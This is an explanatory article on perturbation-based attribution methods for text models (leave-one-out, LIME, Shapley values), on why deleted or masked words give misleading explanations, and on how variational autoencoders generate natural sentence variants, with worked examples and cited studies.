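# Generating realistic text perturbations with variational autoencoders to explain text models

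## How does changing a text show what a model relies on?

Perturbation-based explanation methods aim to find which parts of an input led a machine-learning model to its output. They change the input, run the model again and compare the results. For text, they usually delete words. Deletion is simple and takes little computation, but it leaves broken sentences of a kind that rarely appeared in the model's training data. Some researchers have therefore proposed using natural-sounding variants from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that encodes a sentence as a vector of numbers and can decode nearby vectors into new sentences.

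These methods usually produce an attribution, which gives each input word a score for how much it contributed to the output. A positive score means the word raised the output, and a negative score means the word lowered it. An attribution applies to a single prediction, and a word that decides the prediction for one review may hardly matter for the next. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made this point in *Why Should I Trust You?* when they distinguished explanations of one prediction from explanations of a whole model.

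*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, distinguishes two broad ways to compute attributions. Gradient-based methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in the input, which requires access to the model's internals. Perturbation-based methods only submit inputs and read the outputs, so they treat the model as a black box even when its internals are available.

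Changing the text and observing the output is often the only option, because companies offer many large language models only through a programming interface that doesn't expose gradients. Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, call perturbation the primary means of explaining such models. It is also useful when a developer has full access, because a method that uses only queries works on any model and can therefore be used to compare a random forest with a neural network. Models that generate text can give different answers to the same prompt by chance, so Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare many sampled answers before and after a change. A classifier that returns a fixed probability for each text is easier to probe and is enough to show the principle.

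### Removing one word at a time

*Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2023) uses a short Yelp restaurant review, "the desserts were very bland", which a neural network rated negative with a confidence of 0.99. A reader can guess which words ought to matter in it. A much simpler classifier, invented here to make the arithmetic easy to follow, returns the probability that a review is negative. An empty text gets 0.50. The word "bland" adds 0.35, "very" adds 0.10 but only if "bland" is present, and "desserts" subtracts 0.05. The words "the" and "were" change nothing. The whole sentence gets 0.50 + 0.35 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.90.

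Someone who can only query this classifier does not know these rules. The most direct way to recover them is leave-one-out, which means deleting one word, querying the model again, and scoring the deleted word by the drop in predicted probability.

| Deleted word | Remaining text | Probability of "negative" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | the desserts were very bland | 0.90 | |
| the | desserts were very bland | 0.90 | 0.00 |
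| desserts | the were very bland | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| were | the desserts very bland | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| very | the desserts were bland | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| bland | the desserts were very | 0.45 | 0.45 |

This method ranks the words correctly with only five extra queries. The negative score of "desserts" means that the classifier gives its prediction a higher probability without the word. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used such scores to find mistakes in sentiment models. They measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, which is similar to the drop in probability. One of their most negative scores belonged to "revelatory" in a review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". The review was negative overall, and removing the word of praise improved the network's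 prediction.

Leave-one-out can give misleading scores when words act together. The scores in the table add up to 0.50, but the classifier's output rises by only 0.40, from 0.50 for an empty text to 0.90 for the full one. Deleting either "very" or "bland" removes the extra 0.10 that the two words add together, so the method counts it twice. Redundant words cause the opposite error. If a review contains both "bland" and "tasteless", and either is enough to produce the prediction, deleting just one doesn't change the output. Both words then score zero, even though the prediction depends on at least one of them being present.

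### LIME: fitting a simple model to many deletions

Several words can also be deleted at once. A binary mask records which words stay, with a 1 for each word kept and a 0 for each word deleted. For example, the mask 1 1 1 0 1 deletes the fourth word of a five-word text and leaves "the desserts were bland". A five-word text has 2⁵ = 32 possible masks, including the one that keeps every word and the one that deletes them all. A text of twenty different words has more than a million.

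LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, draws a random sample of masks. The perturbed texts that result form a neighbourhood of the original. LIME queries the black box on each of them, gives each a weight according to its closeness to the original, and fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the black box on this neighbourhood. The surrogate can be a decision tree or a list of rules, but it is usually linear:

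$$g(z') = w_0 + w_1 z'_1 + \dots + w_d z'_d$$

Here $z'$ is the mask, $d$ is the number of different words, and the coefficient $w_i$ becomes the attribution of word $i$. LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise a weighted squared error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $z$ is the text that the mask leaves over, $f(z)$ is the black box's output for it, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight, which shrinks as $z$ moves away from the original text $x$. A further term keeps the surrogate simple, for instance by limiting how many words may have a nonzero coefficient.

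*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) examines the standard implementation of LIME, which draws 5,000 samples by default. For each sample, it first picks how many words to delete, with every number from one to $d$ equally likely, and then picks the words. For the dessert review, the 5,000 samples repeat the same 31 altered texts, and about 1,000 of the samples are empty. Cai and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of dropping words, because a short input has too few different neighbours.

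The weight, as Mardaoui and Garreau show, depends only on how many words are missing. If $s$ of the $d$ words are gone, it equals

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

with a default bandwidth $\nu$ of 0.25. In a five-word text, one deletion gives a weight of 0.91 and four deletions give 0.09. So "the desserts were bland" and "the desserts were very" count as equally close to the original, although one keeps the complaint and the other loses it. There is no principled way to choose the bandwidth either. In one of their experiments the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

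With these defaults, the weighted fit to the invented classifier gives "bland" 0.415, "very" 0.065 and "desserts" −0.054. It also gives "the" and "were" −0.004 each, although the classifier ignores them. A linear fit cannot represent a bonus that depends on two words at once, so it spreads the error over the sentence. The effect is negligible here, but Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model that is strongly non-linear even close to the input may have no faithful linear explanation. Repeated runs can also disagree because the masks are random. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME stays popular despite this documented instability because it is fast and works with any model.

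### Shapley values: averaging over every context

The double counting in leave-one-out arises because the method tests each word in only one context, the otherwise complete sentence. Shapley values test it in all of them. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it jointly. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought them together with LIME and several other methods under the name SHAP. With $F$ for the set of all words in the text and $f(S)$ for the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present, the score of word $i$ is

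$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the marginal contribution of word $i$, the change in the model's output when the word is added to those in $S$. If the words are added to an empty text in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. The formula does not specify what the model should receive in place of the absent words, and researchers disagree about this choice. The simplest option is to delete them.

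In the invented classifier, the marginal contribution of "very" is 0.10 if "bland" has already been added and zero otherwise. In a random order, "bland" comes before "very" half the time, so the contribution of "very" averages 0.05. The other 0.05 of the shared bonus goes to "bland", for a total of 0.40.

| Word | Leave-one-out | LIME | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.00 | −0.004 | 0.00 |
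| desserts | −0.05 | −0.054 | −0.05 |
| were | 0.00 | −0.004 | 0.00 |
| very | 0.10 | 0.065 | 0.05 |
| bland | 0.45 | 0.415 | 0.40 |
| Sum | 0.50 | 0.418 | 0.40 |

Only the Shapley values add up to 0.40, the difference between the model's outputs for the full sentence and the empty one. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have this property and meet two other requirements. A feature absent from the original input must get a score of zero, and a word's score must not fall when the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context.

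Calculating Shapley values exactly takes many queries. The dessert review needs all 32 masks, and each further word doubles the count. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how, in practice, software samples some random orders and averages over those. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead recovers the Shapley values from LIME's own regression by changing the weights. The new weights are symmetric, so a text missing four of its five words counts as much as a text missing one, whereas under LIME's default it counts a tenth as much. To divide credit fairly, Shapley values therefore rely more heavily than LIME on texts with most of their words missing. In the average that gives "bland" its score, a fifth of the weight falls on comparing that single word with an empty text.

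### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most readers would accept any column of that table because they would have picked "bland" themselves, so their agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Researchers had often confused the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds sensible but does not match the model's reasoning. This may be worse than no explanation, because it gives the judge a reason to trust the prediction.

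An explanation that looks absurd is often useful because it can expose a flaw in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME identified words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re" as important, though they have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the class "Atheism". The classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the dataset, which its accuracy did not reveal.

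Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Researchers instead run tests on the model, and the common ones again delete words. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), for example, uses comprehensiveness, which measures how far the prediction falls without the top-scoring words, and sufficiency, which checks whether those words alone reproduce it. In the invented example, removing "very bland" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.45, and keeping only "very bland" gives 0.95, so the explanation passes both tests. The tests may disagree on harder cases. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite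 orders.

### What the deletions take for granted

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, differ in three choices: how they remove parts of the input, which model output they measure, and how they summarize the results. Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values, as described here, differ only in the third. These methods and the deletion tests of faithfulness all measure the model's response to sentences with words removed, and assume that this response is informative about how the model handles the intact sentence.

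The assumption holds for the invented classifier because its rule treats a fragment as just a shorter list of words. A real network has learned from whole reviews. If it returns 0.45 for "the desserts were very", the cause may be the missing complaint, which the score for "bland" should capture, or the incomplete sentence, which training did little to prepare the network for. The subtraction gives "bland" a score of 0.45 either way. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *LIME-LLM*, where deletion can reduce "The movie was bad" to "movie bad", and they consider a model's predictions on such text unreliable.

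## Why do deleted and replaced words give misleading explanations?

Suppose a second hypothetical classifier was trained on complete reviews, as a real network would be. It gives "the desserts were very bland" a 0.95 probability of being negative. Deleting "were" leaves "the desserts very bland" and lowers the probability to 0.50. Leave-one-out therefore gives "were" a score of 0.45, which wrongly suggests that the verb expresses much of the complaint. Replacing "were" with "are" keeps the probability at 0.95, so the score is zero.

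The score from deletion is the sum of two differences:

$$0.95 - 0.50 = \underbrace{(0.95 - 0.95)}_{\text{"were" against "are"}} + \underbrace{(0.95 - 0.50)}_{\text{"are" against no verb}}$$

The first difference shows whether this particular verb matters, and the second shows whether it matters that the sentence has a verb at all. Someone who sees "were" highlighted will probably assume that this particular verb matters. The zero shows only that the classifier treats these two verbs alike.

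"The desserts very bland" is off-distribution, meaning unlike the texts in the model's training data. Off-distribution texts distort explanations in several ways.

### Outputs that the training data did not determine

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues objected that removing parts of an input mixes the effect of missing information with that of unfamiliar input. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) considers this argument too weak, because for a single trained model, removing a word clearly caused any change in output. The paper's own objection is that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on off-distribution text the data give little guidance and the output depends more on accidents of training, such as the model's random initial weights. Hase and colleagues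 call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because they convey a different kind of information than people expect.

Their example uses BERT, a language model often adapted to classification, to rate single words as positive or negative. To explain a rating, the method replaces the word with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, an input that never occurs in the training data for this task. If that output happens to be 0.90 positive, a word rated 0.99 gets a score of 0.09, the difference between the two. With a different random start, the output might have been 0.10, and the same word would have scored 0.89.

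### Broken grammar and changed answers

Deleting words can distort the explanation of a whole text. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a sentiment model that treats ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece" lowers the probability of "positive", but so does any other deletion that makes the sentence ungrammatical. Many words in a positive review then seem important, whether or not they express a sentiment, while hardly any in a negative review do, because the model still classifies the ungrammatical text as negative.

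On tasks about grammar itself, a deletion can change the correct answer. The CoLA dataset asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Deleting "They" from "They can sing" makes the sentence unacceptable, so a perfect classifier would change its answer and "They" would get a high score. Many other words in acceptable sentences would get high scores for the same reason, so the scores would provide little information about this sentence in particular. Deletion works better on some faulty sentences. Removing "many" from "many evidence was provided" fixes the sentence, which correctly identifies "many" as the source of the error.

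Harbecke and Alt compared the importance scores obtained by deleting words with those obtained by substituting plausible replacements. The average correlation was 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for CoLA, a dataset of grammatical acceptability judgments. The two methods therefore disagree most about grammar, but the correlations don't show which method is right.

Deleting words from a short text also leaves few complete statements. Of the 31 altered versions of "the desserts were very bland", only three are still complete: those without "the", without "very", or without both. All three keep "bland", so if LIME used only these, it could not score the word that matters most. Longer texts have many more combinations, but LIME's default sampling deletes about half the words on average, so most of the neighbourhood is still broken text.

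### Confident answers to leftover words

Deleting words does not always change a model's prediction. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word that seemed to matter least, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. They tried this on SQuAD, where a model answers questions about a paragraph; VQA, where it answers questions about an image; and SNLI, a test of natural language inference, where it decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

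The questions in SQuAD and VQA shrank to 2.3 words on average, and the second sentences in SNLI to 1.5. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers 200 examples from each task. On SQuAD, the workers' F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 81 for the original questions to 32 for the reduced ones. On VQA, their accuracy fell from 76% to 41%. When choosing between a reduced text and one shortened at random to the same length, they picked each about equally often.

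Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because training pushes a model towards confident answers on real examples and never teaches it to be unsure about fragments. In one SQuAD question, about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, "Broncos" scored as the least important word, although the paragraph described two teams and the question made no sense without the name. They regard that low score as accurate, because the model really did rely little on the name. But scores can also change abruptly as words are removed. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single word that had seemed unimportant was removed. LIME and Shapley values average over many such shortened texts.

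### How current language models react

The models that Feng and colleagues tested date from 2017. In a related experiment in November 2026, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large language models on natural language inference questions with whole classes of words deleted. Without nouns, several models mostly gave a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of the intact questions in the MNLI dataset and to 87% of those without nouns. The share rose from 63% to 96% for Muse Glimmer 30B, but only from 38% to 44% for OLMo 3 32B.

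Such a shift can distort an attribution. If the default answer differs from the original prediction, removing almost any noun will lower the probability of that prediction and make the noun look important. If the two are the same, even a decisive noun may seem irrelevant. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for the shift by subtracting each answer's average score over all questions. After this correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI when nouns were removed, up from 22%.

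How much accuracy a model loses depends on which words are missing. Without determiners such as "the", the six models with corrected scores kept 91% to 95% of their above-chance accuracy. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) also removed prepositions, conjunctions and other function words, and GPT-4o's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 89.8% to 74.4%. With only nouns, verbs and numbers left, it fell to 22.1%. Even a good model should lose some accuracy, because a preposition can determine which number to subtract from which.

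An answer that stays the same after words are deleted can still be based on meaningful cues in the remaining text. Without nouns, the systems that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset designed to contain fewer superficial cues. The same contrast appeared on new questions that none of the models could have seen in training. In MNLI, words such as "not" and "never" often signal a contradiction, and removing nouns leaves these words in place. Earlier researchers had found similar cues in SNLI, so some of the confident answers that Feng and colleagues recorded there may be based on real patterns in the dataset that people do not notice.

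*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports that models' answers kept their content when an average of 65% of the characters were removed from longer prompts that contained worked examples. The figure reached 87% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. These prompts are repetitive, so this is weaker evidence of a fault than a model's answer to the question "did". *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a language model may also respond to unnatural text by refusing to answer, and a refusal doesn't show how important the missing words were.

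Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study the drift towards one answer under the name "missingness bias". They compare how often a model predicts each class $c$ on intact inputs, $p_c$, and on inputs with parts removed, $q_c$:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

When predictions on intact texts split evenly between two classes, the bias is zero if predictions on damaged texts also split evenly, and 0.37 if 90% of them go to one class. The clearest example is a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but predicted "healthy" after irrelevant areas were blacked out, even though the tumour was still visible.

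### What each substitute breaks

Many methods replace a word with something supposedly neutral, such as a vector of zeros, instead of deleting it. A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector called an embedding. The network processes an all-zero vector as just another input, not as an absence of information. Harbecke and Alt point out that a vector that belongs to no token corresponds to no possible text, so the network never receives it when training on text.

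The unknown-word token stands for any word outside a model's vocabulary. Replacing a word with this token keeps the word's place in the sentence, but the model's prediction is still based on a sentence with a missing word. Many current models split rare words into smaller pieces, so the token rarely appears in their training data.

Replacing words with the mask token can give misleading explanations even for BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which learn language by filling in masked words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) explains that this training usually masks only 12% or 15% of the tokens, while tests of explanations may mask all of them. Models are also likely to lose what they learned about the mask token during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts them to a task. After ordinary fine-tuning, RoBERTa did worse on fully masked texts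 than a rule that always picks the most common class. Models that write text one token at a time are usually not trained with a mask token.

Another method replaces a word with a real word whose embedding is close to the original's. Embeddings largely reflect the contexts words appear in, which opposites often share, so the neighbours of "bland" might include both "tasteless" and "spicy". Replacing "bland" with "tasteless" keeps the complaint and gives "bland" a score near zero, while replacing it with "spicy" removes the complaint. The search also ignores the rest of the sentence, so it may replace "were" with "was" and produce "the desserts was very bland".

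Hase and colleagues measured how much several of these choices reduce accuracy when 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens are removed at random. They trained BERT and RoBERTa models from ten random starts each, on SNLI and on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. Accuracy fell comparatively little when they used the mask token or changed the attention mask, which determines which tokens the network can use. On SST-2, zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than mask tokens did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.7 points more than changing the attention mask did. Averaging over plausible words from a language model often gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best option, but such words can change the correct answer, so accuracy is a poor measure of how natural they are.

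All these models were fine-tuned for their task. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) compared a fine-tuned version of Google's small language model Gemma with a version trained to follow instructions in general. They replaced the 10% to 50% of tokens in SST-2 sentences that an attribution method ranked highest. They counted an altered sentence as off-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences. The ranges below cover three attribution methods.

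| Substitute | Off-distribution for fine-tuned Gemma | Off-distribution for instruction-trained Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| mask token | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| attention mask | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| words written by another language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

The low figures for the fine-tuned version do not prove that broken text is harmless to it, because the test relies on the model's own probabilities, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to unusual style. For the instruction-trained version, the choice of replacement also changed which attribution method looked most faithful. The rankings agreed well only when a language model wrote the replacements.

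### Training the model on masked text

Another remedy is to train the model on damaged text. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their models to make less confident predictions on inputs with words removed. The shortest SQuAD questions that preserved an answer then grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

Hase and colleagues went further with what they call Counterfactual Training. For every training text, they added a copy with the original label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. The remaining words may not be enough to determine that label. For example, "The desserts were very" might come from a complaint or from praise. If both occur equally often in training, the model minimises its training error by outputting 0.50, which is now a learned estimate based on the remaining words.

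This training lowered accuracy on intact texts by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. In tests with BERT on SNLI, it raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of substitute then made almost no difference. But explanations often scored worse on the usual tests of faithfulness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3. Hase and colleagues explain that inputs unlike the training data make it easier to find deletions that push a model's confidence to an extreme. A high score for an ordinary model may therefore partly reflect how badly it handles damaged text.

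Madsen and colleagues developed a similar method for RoBERTa and tested it on 16 datasets. They masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in half of each training batch and left the other half intact. Performance on intact texts did not fall overall, although training took about twice as long and sometimes failed on artificial datasets. After ordinary fine-tuning, a statistical test often found masked texts consistently off-distribution, but it no longer did after this training.

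Madsen and colleagues could then test an attribution by masking the highest-scoring tokens step by step and checking whether performance fell faster than with random masking. On SST-2, the area between the two performance curves was 51.6% for leave-one-out and 12.2% for a simple gradient method. They conclude that their training makes explanations based on masking more faithful. The evidence is indirect, because they could not run the same test on ordinary models, for which masked text is off-distribution.

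None of this helps someone who can only query a model through an API. A developer who can retrain the model gets attributions for the new version, which may not hold for the one already in use. Madsen and colleagues' method also requires a model that already has a mask token, so it does not directly apply to models that generate text one token at a time.

Sridhar and colleagues therefore leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs. They fit a linear transformation that brings the model's class scores for damaged inputs closer to its predictions for intact ones. The transformation has only 20 parameters when there are four possible answers. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on medical exam questions. In one question for GPT-4o-mini, the correction gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine). This is medically plausible, but it doesn't show that the explanation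 is faithful to the model.

The correction needs the model's class scores, which some commercial interfaces do not provide. It also applies the same formula to every text. It can remove a general tendency to predict "negative", but if a classifier returns 0.50 for every broken sentence, no formula can recover each missing word's contribution from that score. Someone who can only query such a classifier has to send it texts in which the replacements leave the sentences natural.

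## How does a variational autoencoder produce variants of a sentence?

An autoencoder can produce natural replacements because it rewrites the whole sentence instead of cutting words out. It consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns a sentence into a latent vector, typically a list of a few dozen to a few hundred numbers, and the decoder turns the vector back into a sentence. Training requires only unlabelled sentences and adjusts both networks until the decoder reproduces the encoder's input.

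To get a variant of "the desserts were very bland", one can encode it as a vector, change the vector slightly and decode the result. This works if nearby vectors decode to similar sentences, such as "the desserts were quite bland" or "the cakes were very dry". In an ordinary autoencoder, nearby vectors often don't decode to similar sentences.

### Gaps between the sentences

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) used an ordinary autoencoder to encode "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal". They then decoded points on the line between the two vectors. Around the middle, the decoder produced "horses are to buy any groceries".

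During training, the decoder receives only the exact vectors that the encoder assigns to training sentences. Training therefore doesn't determine what the decoder writes for other vectors, just as a classifier's training does little to determine its output for broken text. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes an autoencoder whose decoder can write something completely unrelated after a minor change to a latent vector, even though the autoencoder reproduces its input almost without error.

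### Encoding a sentence as a region

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes each input as a region of the latent space instead of a point. For every latent dimension, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation, or spread, $\sigma$. These define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution $q(z|x)$ over the latent vectors $z$ that can represent the sentence $x$. The decoder is trained to reconstruct the sentence from a random sample of this distribution.

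If reconstruction were the only goal, training would shrink every spread towards zero and turn the regions back into points. The training objective therefore also contains a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\bigl[\log p(x|z)\bigr]}_{\text{reconstruction}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)}_{\text{penalty}}$$

The reconstruction term is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original sentence, averaged over samples of $z$. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the sentence's region with the prior $p(z)$, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. Training maximises $\mathcal{L}$. Kingma and Welling showed that $\mathcal{L}$ is never larger than $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the sentence under the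 whole model, so a high value guarantees that the model assigns high probability to real sentences.

Muñoz and Ramele (2026), in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*, derive the penalty step by step. For one dimension it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\bigr)$$

and the values for all dimensions add up. A mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5 give ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.82 nats, where a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. A mean of 0 and a spread of 1 match the prior exactly and give zero.

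| Mean | Spread | KL penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 4.11 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 12.82 |

The penalty rises when a region moves away from the centre and when it shrinks towards a point. A region with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.82 nats. To outweigh this, the region must raise the log-probability of the sentence by more than 0.82, which makes the sentence at least 2.3 times as probable.

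This penalty makes the regions cluster around the centre and overlap. Most points there lie inside the region of some training sentence, so the decoder has been trained on such points. Bowman and colleagues decoded the points between two random vectors of a VAE, and every resulting sentence was grammatical. One path went from "i want to talk to you" through "i want to be with you" to "she did n't want to be with him".

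Closing the gaps does not by itself place similar sentences near each other. If a point is equally likely to have come from either of two sentences, an ideal decoder gives each a probability of one half. The reconstruction loss is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whether the sentences differ in one word or in all of them. Neural networks often group similar sentences anyway, because their outputs tend to change gradually with the latent vector, but the training objective does not guarantee it.

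### Training through a random step

Random sampling creates a technical difficulty. Training a neural network relies on gradients, which show how a small change to each internal number would change the objective. A random draw has no such gradient, so the decoder's errors could not correct the encoder. Kingma and Welling solved this by drawing the random number separately:

$$z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

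For example, with a mean of 1, a spread of 0.5 and a random draw $\varepsilon$ of −0.6, the sample $z$ is 1 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.7. With $\varepsilon$ fixed, raising the mean by 0.01 raises $z$ by 0.01, and raising the spread by 0.01 lowers it by 0.006. The gradient can therefore pass from the decoder through $z$ to the encoder. Kingma and Welling found that one sample per training example was enough when each training step averaged over about 100 examples.

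### Sampling near a sentence

A trained VAE produces variants of a sentence in three steps. The encoder computes the mean and spread for the sentence, a random number generator picks latent vectors near the mean, and the decoder turns each vector into text. The sampling step can be written as

$$\tilde{z} = \mu + \alpha\,\sigma\varepsilon$$

with a fresh $\varepsilon$ for every dimension and every variant. The factor $\alpha$ controls how far the samples stray. At 1 they come from the region on which the decoder trained, while larger values give more varied sentences that may have little to do with the original. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, used such a factor when they applied this recipe to explain translations.

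The decoder adds randomness if it picks each word by chance. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word, so all variation comes from the latent vector. Using greedy decoding, Bowman and colleagues' VAE reproduced "i went to the kitchen" exactly when it decoded the mean of the sentence's region. Samples from the region gave "i went to my apartment", "i looked around the room" and "i turned back to the table". All are natural sentences about someone moving or looking around indoors, and each differs from the original in several words, without anyone choosing which words would change.

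The model reconstructed other inputs less accurately. For "we looked out at the setting sun", even the mean decoded to "they were laughing at the same time". Accuracy also fell as sentences grew longer. The latent vectors mostly encoded the number of words, their parts of speech and some information about the topic. Sentences with opposite sentiment, such as "the pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile", could lie close together. Variants of a review may therefore include praise as well as complaints. An explanation can use that contrast, but these variants resemble the original only in form.

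### When the decoder ignores the latent vector

Text is harder for VAEs than images because of how the decoder works. It writes one word at a time, and the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words:

$$p(x|z) = \prod_t p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, z)$$

During training, the decoder receives the correct previous words as well as the latent vector, and it can guess the next word well from those words alone. After "the desserts were very", for example, a language model with no latent vector can give "good", "sweet" and "bland" reasonable probabilities. Early in training, the latent vector contains little useful information, and any information the encoder adds to it increases the KL penalty. The encoder may then learn to output a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 for every sentence, which reduces the penalty to zero and makes the decoder an ordinary language model.

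This failure is called posterior collapse or KL vanishing. It is hard to reverse because a decoder that doesn't use the latent vector passes almost no gradient back to the encoder. Bowman and colleagues found that nearly all their training runs collapsed unless they took steps to prevent it. Earlier image VAEs largely avoided the problem because their decoders predicted each pixel independently and needed the latent vector to coordinate the pixels.

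A collapsed VAE cannot be used to explain a text model, because its output no longer depends on the input text. With greedy decoding, it produces much the same sentence for every sample, as *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) reports for a VAE trained without countermeasures. Random decoding would give more variety, but the sentences would still be unrelated to the input.

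Bowman and colleagues proposed two remedies. One, KL annealing, multiplies the KL penalty by a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1. At first, the encoder can store information about the sentence without penalty, and the decoder can learn to use it before the penalty takes effect. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the KL divergence spiked early in training, dropped sharply as the weight rose, and then slowly increased again as the model learned to store more information in the latent vector.

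Word dropout weakens the decoder by replacing a random share of the previous words with the unknown-word token, so the decoder needs the latent vector to fill in what is missing. At the extreme, word dropout replaces all the previous words.

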